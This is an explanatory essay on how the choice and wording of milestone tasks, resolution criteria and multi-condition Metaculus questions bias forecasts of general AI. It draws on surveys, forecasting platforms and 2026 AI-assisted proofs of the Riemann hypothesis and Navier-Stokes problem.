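# How the choice and wording of milestone tasks biases forecasts of general AI capability

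## How a forecast of general AI is made from milestone tasks

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Governments, investors and the laboratories trying to build it want to know when it might arrive. But there is no agreed definition, and nobody can measure generality directly, so forecasters predict achievements they can observe, such as passing an exam, reaching a certain score on a test or solving a famous problem. These achievements are called *milestones*. The *target concept* is the thing the forecaster wants to know about, here general capability.

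The practice of substituting a task for the question of machine intelligence is older than the term AGI. In 1950 Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game that tests whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, describes a pattern that has repeated in the decades since. A system does something new, people largely agree about what it did, and then they find they have no shared rule for deciding whether it counts as general intelligence.

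The latest claims that AGI had arrived came in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI was here, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, more or less agreed. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), pointed out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted test exists. Musser wrote the same month, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that AI met some older definitions of AGI years ago but still lacks faculties that others treat as essential.

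These definitions differ in what they measure as well as in how high they set the bar. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" grades how well a system performs and across how wide a range. Another proposal compares AI with the mental abilities of a well-educated adult. The researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently a system learns new skills. Aguilera Briones describes these as three different quantities rather than three estimates of the same one. OpenAI defines AGI by whether it outperforms people at economically valuable work. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that this definition does not explicitly emphasise generality.

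### Where the forecasts come from

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the main forecasting methods and their weaknesses.

A forecasting platform is a website where people answer precisely worded questions about the future with probabilities. Metaculus, where AI is one of the main subjects, combines the answers into a community prediction, which is the median forecast with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. When the outcome is clear, staff issue an official ruling, called the *resolution*, and each forecaster receives a score.

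Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a scoring rule that rewards exaggeration, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% can expect 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points, but reporting 100% raises the expected score to 0.8. Under a "proper" scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Because the written criteria determine the score, forecasters should base their forecasts on those criteria, even if they think the criteria miss the point of the question.

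On a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as an estimate of its probability. Betting real money gives traders a reason to be accurate, but it also ties up their capital until the question resolves, which could take decades for general AI. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a rich participant can move the price in a long-range market with few trades.

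Expert surveys ask people who know the field, usually AI researchers, for their forecasts. Nobody has to rule on whether an answer came true, so surveyors can use a broader definition than a forecasting platform could, but respondents may never find out whether they were right. The RAND review lists other problems: optimists may be more likely to enter the field, and past forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked (though the data behind that finding are thin). Surveys also show framing effects, where answers change with the wording of a question even though its substance stays the same. In one large survey, the median dates for machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation were 69 years apart.

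A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. People make forecasts from benchmarks by predicting when a score will pass some level or by extending the trend in past scores. Sarma and colleagues describe three problems with this. Leading systems score so close to the top of the scale that the test can no longer distinguish them (saturation). Test questions leak into the training data. The test may also lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the ability its designers say it measures.

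Other forecasts use a level of computing power, rather than a milestone task, as a stand-in for general AI. They project when available computing power will reach that level, which is typically an estimate of the human brain's computing power. These estimates vary by orders of magnitude, and the modellers assume, without demonstrating it, that reaching that level would lead to general AI.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that each has different weaknesses and none seems especially reliable. The RAND team has high confidence in the general shift towards earlier dates, which appears across methods, but low confidence in any particular year. Nobody has a track record of successfully forecasting general AI itself. Some old predictions have already failed, but most were informal and had vague targets, and nobody checked them systematically.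 Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which the experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

### Why nobody can ask the question directly

A forecasting platform needs questions that people can settle. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad one, and suggests asking instead for the country's 2050 score in a published index of freedom. The new question is less ambiguous, but it is about freedom rather than collapse. Chevalier, of Metaculus's staff, has described the same problem with "Will we achieve AGI by 2040?", writing that precise versions of such questions tend to be "too narrow to provide useful answers or too poorly specified to forecast".

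Forecasting general AI directly, without a milestone task as a stand-in, doesn't solve the problem. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades these lists publicly, and counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the previous year's ten predictions. The Korean article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"; Lee, 2026) points out that the new prediction doesn't define AGI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, does define it. Its spring 2026 survey defined AGI as beating the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost, and got a median forecast of 2050. The two dates are 23 years apart, but without a definition for the first, there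 is no way to tell how much of the gap is a disagreement about AI and how much is a difference in what "AGI" means.

### The five steps

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a scheme that social scientists use to measure concepts that are hard to define, such as democracy and ideology. The scheme moves from a broad set of meanings to an explicit definition, then to a measuring instrument, and finally to a measurement. A milestone forecast follows a similar path, but ends with a ruling on whether the milestone was met and a reader's interpretation of the forecast. It has five steps, and a different error can enter at each.

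1. Somebody has a target concept in mind. The error here is mismatch: two people say "AGI" and mean different things. Sarma and colleagues give the case of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right, since one is forecasting what a system can do and the other what happens to the economy.

2. Somebody chooses a task to stand for the concept. The error is a poor proxy, a task that AI can manage without general ability or fail despite having it. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI agent that writes questions, and one tip is to look for a specific indicator that is "a good proxy for a larger thing". Fine advice, but "good" is carrying all the weight. Convenience also plays a part. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*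 rule out most questions that would take staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which favours tasks with a published score over, say, running a hospital department.

3. Somebody writes the *resolution criteria*, the rules that decide whether the event counts as having happened. The error is criteria looser or stricter than the task the writer had in mind. Take ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, the AGI Society reports. A question about reaching 90% that forgot to mention the software would have two defensible answers.

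4. Somebody rules on the outcome. The error is a ruling that departs from what forecasters thought they were predicting. Metaculus compares its criteria to a legal contract and follows the written text wherever it can. If the facts stay murky, staff resolve the question as Ambiguous; if events overturn one of its assumptions, they annul it. Forecasters get no score in either case. When two careful people read the same criteria differently, one of them will probably score badly through no fault of their own, and the community prediction was a blend of answers to two questions all along.

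5. Somebody reads the result as news about general AI. The error is to treat the milestone's probability, or its date, as the target's. Professionals do this too. The summary of the RAND review correctly describes "high-level machine intelligence", the survey term behind one of its headline dates, as machines outperforming people at every task. A later chapter attaches the same survey's numbers to a much milder definition from an older survey, about doing most professions as well as a typical human.

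### From the milestone to the target

Some arithmetic shows how large the reading error can get. Let M be the event that AI reaches the milestone by some date, and G the event that general AI, in whatever sense the reader has in mind, exists by the same date. Then

P(G) = P(G|M) × P(M) + P(G|not M) × P(not M)

Here P(G|M) is the probability of general AI given that the milestone has happened, and P(G|not M) is the probability given that it hasn't.

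As an invented example, suppose a platform gives the milestone a 60% chance, and general AI would be 40% likely if the milestone happened and 5% likely if it didn't. The probability of general AI is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.26. A reader who takes the 60% as a forecast of general AI overestimates its probability by 34 percentage points.

It may be easier to picture a hundred possible futures. AI reaches the milestone in 60 of them, and 24 of those contain general AI. Of the other 40, two do. The 34-point gap is the 36 futures with the milestone but no general AI, minus the two with general AI but no milestone. In general:

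P(M) − P(G) = P(M and not G) − P(G and not M)

The error can also go the other way. Suppose everything else stays the same but P(M) is only 2%, perhaps because the criteria include a fiddly robotics task that general AI, as the reader understands it, would not need to do. Then P(G) = 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.057. A reader who takes the milestone's 2% as the chance of general AI is 3.7 points too low, and the real chance is nearly three times their estimate. With these two conditional probabilities, the error changes direction when P(M) is about 7.7%.

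In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues argue that dates from forecasting platforms and markets are probably too early, because platforms have to narrow "reaching AGI" to something checkable and narrower targets are easier to hit. That seems right for Metaculus, where the median was around 2033 in early 2026 under criteria less demanding than many common definitions. But a narrower target isn't always easier, because each extra condition makes the milestone harder to reach. If general AI doesn't need that condition, the date can come out too late.

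Forecasters could estimate the two conditional probabilities directly with a Metaculus conditional pair, which collects one forecast for the case where a first event happens and another for the case where it doesn't. But both events must already be yes-or-no questions on the site, so G needs its own resolution criteria and becomes a second stand-in. Metaculus also scores only one forecast of the pair, because staff annul the one whose condition fails.

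### Bias and noise

Noise is random scatter, with some forecasters guessing too high and others too low, while bias is a shift in a predictable direction. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise. If each forecaster's error is independent and typically about 20 points, the average of a hundred forecasts will typically be off by about two. Metaculus notes that this works only if the whole group isn't biased in the same way. A badly chosen milestone breaks that condition because everyone is answering the same question. In the example above, a million forecasters could agree on 60% and be exactly right about the milestone, but a reader who took 60% as the chance of general AI would still be 34 points too high.

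Bias normally means a systematic distance from the true value, but without an agreed definition, general AI has no true arrival date. Here, bias can only mean the gap between what a question measures and what a reader takes it to measure, so it depends on the reader. For example, LEAP's 2050 is a date for AI beating top experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, within the cost limit. A reader who takes it as the date when AI matches an ordinary office worker probably has a date that is too late.

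Closing this gap wouldn't make forecasters agree. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about AGI, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

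## Which tasks are chosen as milestones, and why human difficulty misleads

A milestone starts to diverge from general AI when someone chooses the task. The tasks used in forecasts are hard for people, easy for an outsider to grade, and beyond current AI systems. Each preference makes sense on its own, since nobody needs a forecast of something AI already does, and a question that nobody can grade will never resolve. But together they select an unrepresentative sample of intellectual work.

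### Hard for people

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could only play chess. The mistake was natural, because a person who plays chess at that level can usually also read a contract and book a train. Chess skill is therefore a fair sign of other abilities in people, but a machine may have it without the others.

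How hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find easy are often hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers could reach adult standards on intelligence tests or at draughts fairly readily, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec argued that seeing and moving feel easy because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and people aren't very good at it.

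Forecasters who judge a milestone by how hard it is for humans can make two errors. They expect the milestone too late, and they conclude too much about general AI once it happens. These errors push the forecast of general AI in opposite directions, so they can offset each other and go unnoticed for years. In an invented example that ignores futures where general AI arrives without the milestone, one forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance and general AI an 80% chance if it happens, which makes 8% overall. Another gives the milestone 40% and general AI 20% if it happens, which also makes 8%. Their forecasts of general AI match until AI reaches the milestone, when the first rises to 80% and the second to 20%.

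### Easy to grade

AI developers favour easily graded tasks as much as forecasting platforms do, but for a different reason. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the answers a checker accepted. A reliable checker that costs little to run lets developers repeat this millions of times.

Mathematics is the clearest case. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, so the verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. No similar checker exists for a merger negotiation. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, AI companies have fixated on mathematics for over a year, partly because its objectivity suits their aim of building superhuman intelligence.

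Forecasters who pick the tasks that are easiest to grade are also picking the ones that developers can most easily train AI to do. AI will tend to reach such milestones early compared with the rest of intellectual work, so a reader who treats their dates as dates for general AI will expect it too soon.

### Beyond current systems

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and included questions about 39 milestone tasks. Thirty-two of the tasks had hardly changed since the first edition of the survey in 2016, and their descriptions still often refer to what AI couldn't do then. The description of the task of recognising a new object from a single picture notes that neural networks often need hundreds of examples. The Go task is to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they have played. By 2016,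 DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played about 100 million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 games in his life.

AI systems initially score zero on a list of tasks chosen because they currently fail them, and developers can use the list to decide what to work on. Suppose AI systems fail 4,000 of the 10,000 tasks in some field. Somebody publishes 20 of those failures, and developers collect training data for exactly those 20 and fix 15. The score on the list rises from 0 to 75%, but the failure rate across the field falls only from 40% to 39.85%.

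Real fixes usually spread further than that, because training on one kind of problem tends to help with similar ones. Readers of the forecast want to know how far they spread, and measuring this requires a fresh sample of unpublished tasks. Sarma and colleagues list optimisation pressure as one reason benchmarks degrade quickly, and suggest new questions every month and test sets under strict access controls.

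Forecasters can also describe failures more broadly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked its experts what AI's main cognitive limitations were and grouped the answers into seven, including invented facts, missing long-term memory and poor performance on tasks outside the training data. It then asked what share of the panel would still call each one serious at the end of 2030. Developers can't train a model directly on "limited ability to generalize" as they can on 20 named tasks, but the outcome will be decided by the opinions of a panel of experts in January 2031.

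### What became of the 39 tasks

Grace and colleagues ran their survey in autumn 2023. They told respondents to count a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not the lab would choose to. Each respondent got four tasks and gave three pairs of a year and a probability for each. This produced around 250 estimates per task. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date for a task is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

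Most tasks reached even odds within ten years. Grace and colleagues write that all but four did, but they list six exceptions. The longest wait was 27 years, for solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals came next at 22 years, followed by writing a publishable machine learning paper at 19 and wiring a new house at 17. Replicating a machine learning paper and working out the physical laws of a virtual world were both at 12.

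| Task, condensed from the survey's full description | Even odds by | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Given a list of long-standing unsolved maths problems, solve one "without more input from humans" | 2050 | AI has helped to settle two Millennium problems; the amount of human input is in dispute |
| "Routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and come up with the theorems too | 2045 | AI proves new theorems across many fields; how often it also chooses them is less clear |
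| Wire a new home, given one sentence of instructions and the information a human would get | 2040 | No known case |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee | 2033 or earlier | Robots fold laundry in company demonstrations; nobody has established that they match shop staff |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2033 or earlier | Chatbots do this |
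| Build a website that handles payments, from a set of specifications | 2028 or earlier | Coding agents do this |
| Download an open-source language model and fine-tune it to score higher on a chosen benchmark | 2028 or earlier | Coding agents do this |

The two mathematical tasks had the longest forecasts of all 39, and three years later AI has done most of what they describe. The order in which tasks were achieved is stronger evidence of a forecasting error than one early arrival, because even odds by 2050 are compatible with success in 2026. If respondents had only underestimated the general pace of AI, everything would have come early, but house wiring would still have come well before a Millennium problem, and instead the mathematics came first. Respondents seem to have ranked the two roughly by how hard they are for people, since there are many electricians but only one Millennium problem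 had been solved before 2026.

Achieving a task proves that it was feasible, but a task nobody has achieved may also be feasible under the definition used here, because a well-funded laboratory might have been able to build a wiring robot within a year and never tried. The table can therefore show that the mathematical forecasts were too late, but not that the wiring forecast was too early. It also can't separate Moravec's point from the effect of effort, because so much effort went into mathematics.

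The physical rows are also vaguer than the mathematical ones because of the grading filter. A company's video of a robot folding shirts doesn't show how the robot would compare with the median shop employee. That would require timing both in a shop and having someone judge the folding.

These forecasts also changed little after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The average date for the 32 tasks included in both surveys moved earlier by only one year, and the dates for 11 of those tasks moved later.

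### Did AI solve the Riemann hypothesis?

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture, dating from 1859, that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. These zeros hold information about how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 an employee of the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude to make a serious attempt at a proof. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

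TechSpot quoted the mathematician James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from any of these approaches to the hypothesis itself. *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, in Scientific American, concluded that the problem was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. Maynard may well have been right about those particular approaches, but the article's broader conclusion held for only three months.

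On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in the form of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day came the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement certifying that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The volunteers had four things to establish:

1. The official Lean statement of the hypothesis is the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
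2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly the official statement. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland (2026), at MIT, recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the code had passed Lean's core checker. Checking the proof of one of the most famous conjectures in mathematics took about a day.

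Few people had expected the problem to be solved so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050, which is also the year that Grace and colleagues got for their task.

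Whether AI solved it is a separate question, and accounts differ in how they credit AI, which can decide how a forecasting question resolves. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he discovered the proof "working with Claude". The headline of the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) also includes "with the help of AI". The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and didn't mention AI.

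The 2025 LEAP question, which has the loosest wording, was whether AI will "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium problems by the end of 2027, 2030 or 2040. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report a median of 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

A Yes requires credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI substantially assisted them. The assistance is substantial if most of a panel of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The Riemann proof looks like a Yes in substance, but it could still fail to resolve as Yes in two ways.

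Williams reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a rival 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they are still working through it. If it holds up, someone could argue that proving the hypothesis never required AI. But the panel's statement is about the AI-assisted part of the solution, so the panel can still agree that nobody would have produced this particular proof without Claude.

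The other is timing, because the institute's prize rules call for publication and then a two-year wait before it considers an award. If the institute reports nothing until then, the 2027 question resolves No for a problem that AI helped solve in 2026.

If the question said only "AI solves", without "or substantially assist", it would have two defensible answers for the same event. Because Alpöge guided the work, one careful reader would say that a mathematician solved the problem with a very good tool, and another would say that AI solved it under supervision.

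In the survey by Grace and colleagues, AI has to solve a problem unaided, "without more input from humans" once it has the list. The Riemann proof doesn't qualify because a mathematician guided the AI. Metaculus (2024) has a stricter question, which requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication of its proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof wasn't produced independently and hasn't yet been published in such a journal. Harrison Dupré says it would fill more than 250,000 pages, so a journal might want a shorter version.

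The median forecast on the Metaculus question was December 2035, and the middle half of forecasts ran from before 2030 to August 2045. The median was about 15 years earlier than the survey's date, even though the Metaculus question had tougher rules. But only 17 people had forecast, and they were a different group from the survey's respondents and answered at a different time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the wording.

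The other Millennium problem solved in 2026 gives a different pattern of verdicts. The problem is whether the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down, and in September an internal OpenAI model showed that they can. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Alpöge, alleged in a public statement that OpenAI had completed the solution with a single prompt after hearing about their method. If so, the model came much closer to working unaided. The method builds on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, but mathematicians routinely use each other's published ideas and still get the credit. It would be harder to give the model the credit if the solution relied on an unpublished tip.

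The doubt here is whether OpenAI's proof "solves" the problem. The proof depends on a term that the institute includes in its official version of the problem but most experts leave out, so some mathematicians may say that OpenAI found a loophole. Williams adds that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result of their own on 20 November.

"Assists" also covers very different amounts of human work. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics who got a proof by asking ChatGPT. Price and Alpöge both solved a problem with AI's help, but in Price's case there is little doubt that ChatGPT did the mathematics.

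### When a hard task is good evidence

Hard tasks are still informative. Williams quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described the Riemann hypothesis as the "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" that people had named in advance. Williams also offers the opposite reading, that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that AI could solve the hardest problems in those fields while struggling to plan a wedding.

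To choose between these readings, one has to ask how likely AI *without* general ability would have been to do the same thing. With M for the milestone and G for general AI, as before, the rule for updating is

odds of G after M = odds of G before M × P(M|G) / P(M|not G)

Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% for general AI and is 95% sure that general AI would reach the milestone. If more limited AI would have had only a 5% chance of reaching it, success raises the forecast to 68%. If more limited AI would have had a 60% chance, success raises the forecast to just 15%. How hard the task is for humans isn't part of this calculation. A quick way to check answers and years of targeted effort matter because they raise the chance that limited AI reaches the milestone.

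By this standard the Riemann proof is weaker evidence of general capability than its fame suggests, since developers had pushed hard on mathematics and had Lean to grade the attempts. It is still much better evidence than Deep Blue's victory. Buckmaster called the Navier-Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", but Deep Blue was a chess machine, while Claude also writes software, and Sutherland used its coding agent to run the checks on the proof.

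Results across several fields are also better evidence of research ability than success on one problem. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists results by OpenAI's Astra in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography, a range that would be unlikely for a system tuned to one famous problem. Claude's partial result in August came from a failed attempt at something else. Because nobody had picked it as a target, it is a better sign of research ability than another solved problem from a list. All of these results are in mathematics, however, so they are little evidence of ability at other kinds of tasks.

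Forecasters disagree about that ratio as well as about dates. The research group Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. But Epoch AI also notes that someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think such machines are far off, because they consider benchmarks a poor proxy for general capability. The same proof should therefore shift the forecasts of these two kinds of forecaster by very different amounts.

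Failure at an easy task can be stronger evidence than success at a hard one. Suppose general AI would plan an ordinary wedding competently 98% of the time, and more limited AI 50% of the time. A failure then divides the odds that a system is general AI by 25, so a forecaster who started at 50% should drop to about 4%. This applies only to tasks that the definition of general AI includes. If the definition covers only intellectual work, a robot's failure to wire a house is no evidence against general AI.

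## Definitions with several conditions: the Metaculus questions on general AI

A limited AI system might pass any one test, so a question about general AI can require several very different tests at once. Two Metaculus questions from 2020 do this. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) set four conditions that a typical college-educated person could easily meet. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) opened seven months later with four harder conditions, which at least some people could meet. By October 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the first and 1,900 the second.

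### The eight conditions

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the original text of the "weakly general" question. One AI system must:

1. "Reliably" pass a Turing test comparable to the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots.
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which common sense has to settle what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", "it" is the trophy. Change "big" to "small" and "it" is the suitcase.
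3. Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system has to read the paper from images, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for AI because a player has to do a lot of things right before scoring any points.

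Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a copy of the other question with its older wording. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, one system must:

1. Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
2. Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car from human-readable instructions, given suitable robot hardware.
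3. Score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.
4. Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming problems, with one attempt at each.

The MMLU condition later became easier. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the March 2026 wording, which still requires a 90% average but no longer sets a minimum for each subject.

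Both questions also require a "unified" system, such as one that can explain its reasoning on an exam question or describe what it sees while playing a game. This requirement is meant to rule out four specialist programs behind one interface.

### The last condition sets the date

If T1 is the date when AI meets the first condition, T2 the date for the second, and so on, the question resolves to the latest of them:

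T = max(T1, ..., Tn)

The chance of a Yes by some date is therefore the chance that AI has met every condition by then. Suppose each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance that AI meets all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that AI meets either all of them or none, the chance is 80%.

The true probability is probably somewhere in between, because general progress in AI helps with all four conditions. Suppose there is a 75% chance of fast progress, which would give each condition a 95% chance of being met, and a 25% chance of slow progress, which would give each a 35% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, and the chance of meeting all four is 61%.

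If four conditions are independent and equally likely, each must have about an 84% chance of being met before the chance of meeting all four reaches 50%. A forecaster whose median for each condition is 2030 should therefore have a later median for the whole question, possibly much later if they think any of the conditions could take decades.

One odd condition can largely determine the forecast. Suppose three conditions each have a 95% chance of being met and a fourth has 30%. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all four is 26%, and it would rise only to 30% if AI had already met the first three. However the conditions are correlated, the chance of meeting all four can't exceed 30%. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the fourth condition, which could be the one least related to general AI. For a reader who cares about intellectual work, that would be the requirement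 to assemble a model car.

The "unified" requirement can delay the date further, because the question stays open until a single system meets every condition, even if different systems have together met them all.

### What is holding up the "weakly general" question?

Forecasters disagree about which condition is hardest to meet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is the Turing test, because only that condition is adversarial, so a judge who finds a weak point can keep probing it. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on No because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified system conditions. Another thought that only the Turing test and the unified system conditions had yet to be met, and called the Turing test "beyond trivial".

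In February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd test, GPT-4 with the SAT and GPT-4.5 with a test equivalent to the Loebner Prize, which left only the Atari game. The question requires a single model to meet all four conditions, though this may not matter much, since newer models can usually do what older ones could. More importantly, the Turing test and the SAT count as met only on a generous reading.

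In the Turing test study that Manifold traders cited, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the test lasted five minutes. The Loebner finals were much tougher: according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes, so a bot had to pass as human for 100 minutes in all. The post estimates that even an unpractised judge could typically spot a bot of that era within two minutes. GPT-4.5 clearly did better than that, but fooling ordinary participants for five minutes is weak evidence that it could fool an expert for 25.

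A chatbot also has to avoid answering questions that most people couldn't. Steve Worswick, who built the bot that won the bronze medal in 2018, pointed out that giving the exact population of Norway wouldn't seem very human. A judge could also ask for something that commercial chatbots refuse to help with, and identify the chatbot by its refusal. Developers could probably train a model to avoid both problems, but a model that withholds correct answers is a worse product.

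The word "reliably" is also a problem. To win silver, a bot had to fool at least two of the four judges. If a bot imitated a person perfectly, the judges could only guess, and each would be wrong half the time. The chance that at least two would be wrong is 11/16, or 69%, so the bot would miss the medal in almost a third of contests.

The organisers of the Loebner Prize held the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then discontinued it, so nobody awards the silver medal any more. Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as Ambiguous. The "weakly general" question can still be resolved because it requires a test "of the type that would win" the prize, but someone now has to decide which modern tests are of that type. The same issue affects Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, which 791 people had forecast, with a median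 of 60%. In December 2024 it had closed and was waiting for a ruling.

**The SAT.** One trader on Manifold bet that all current language models had SAT mathematics questions in their training data, and that nobody would remove them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria". That seems likely. Developers rarely publish their training data, so an outsider couldn't check whether it stayed within the limit of ten exams. On a strict reading, perhaps no leading model has met this condition, even though AI now proves theorems that professional mathematicians couldn't. The limit becomes harder to satisfy as developers collect more text, even though AI finds the exam easier every year.

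*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o on Montezuma's Revenge without any practice. The model scored 0, against 4,753 for a human. It identified the key as its goal but couldn't control the character well enough to reach it. This is weak evidence about the Metaculus question because GPT-4o is an old model and the condition allows up to 100 hours of learning. Newer systems have done far better at exploring unfamiliar environments, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

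For some time, forecasters have expected AI to master Montezuma's Revenge soon. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a much shorter limit of 30 minutes. In December 2024, the median forecast was 27 July 2025. That date passed, and by November 2025 the median had moved to 29 April 2026. Only about 60 people had forecast, but this shift is what one would expect if forecasters thought AI was nearly capable of the task and underestimated how long someone would take to demonstrate it.

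### The model car and Barnett's replacement

Matthew Barnett, who wrote the "general" question, later commented that an earlier definition of his was "out of date" and that he had written a "more thorough, and clearer" one. His replacement is Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which has no robot, no exam and no programming problems. The whole definition is a Turing test, with much more detailed rules:

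- The test lasts at least two consecutive hours.
- All the judges and all the human participants are experts on current AI and the ways it fails.
- The judges do their best to unmask the AI, and the human participants do their best to prove that they are human.
- The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

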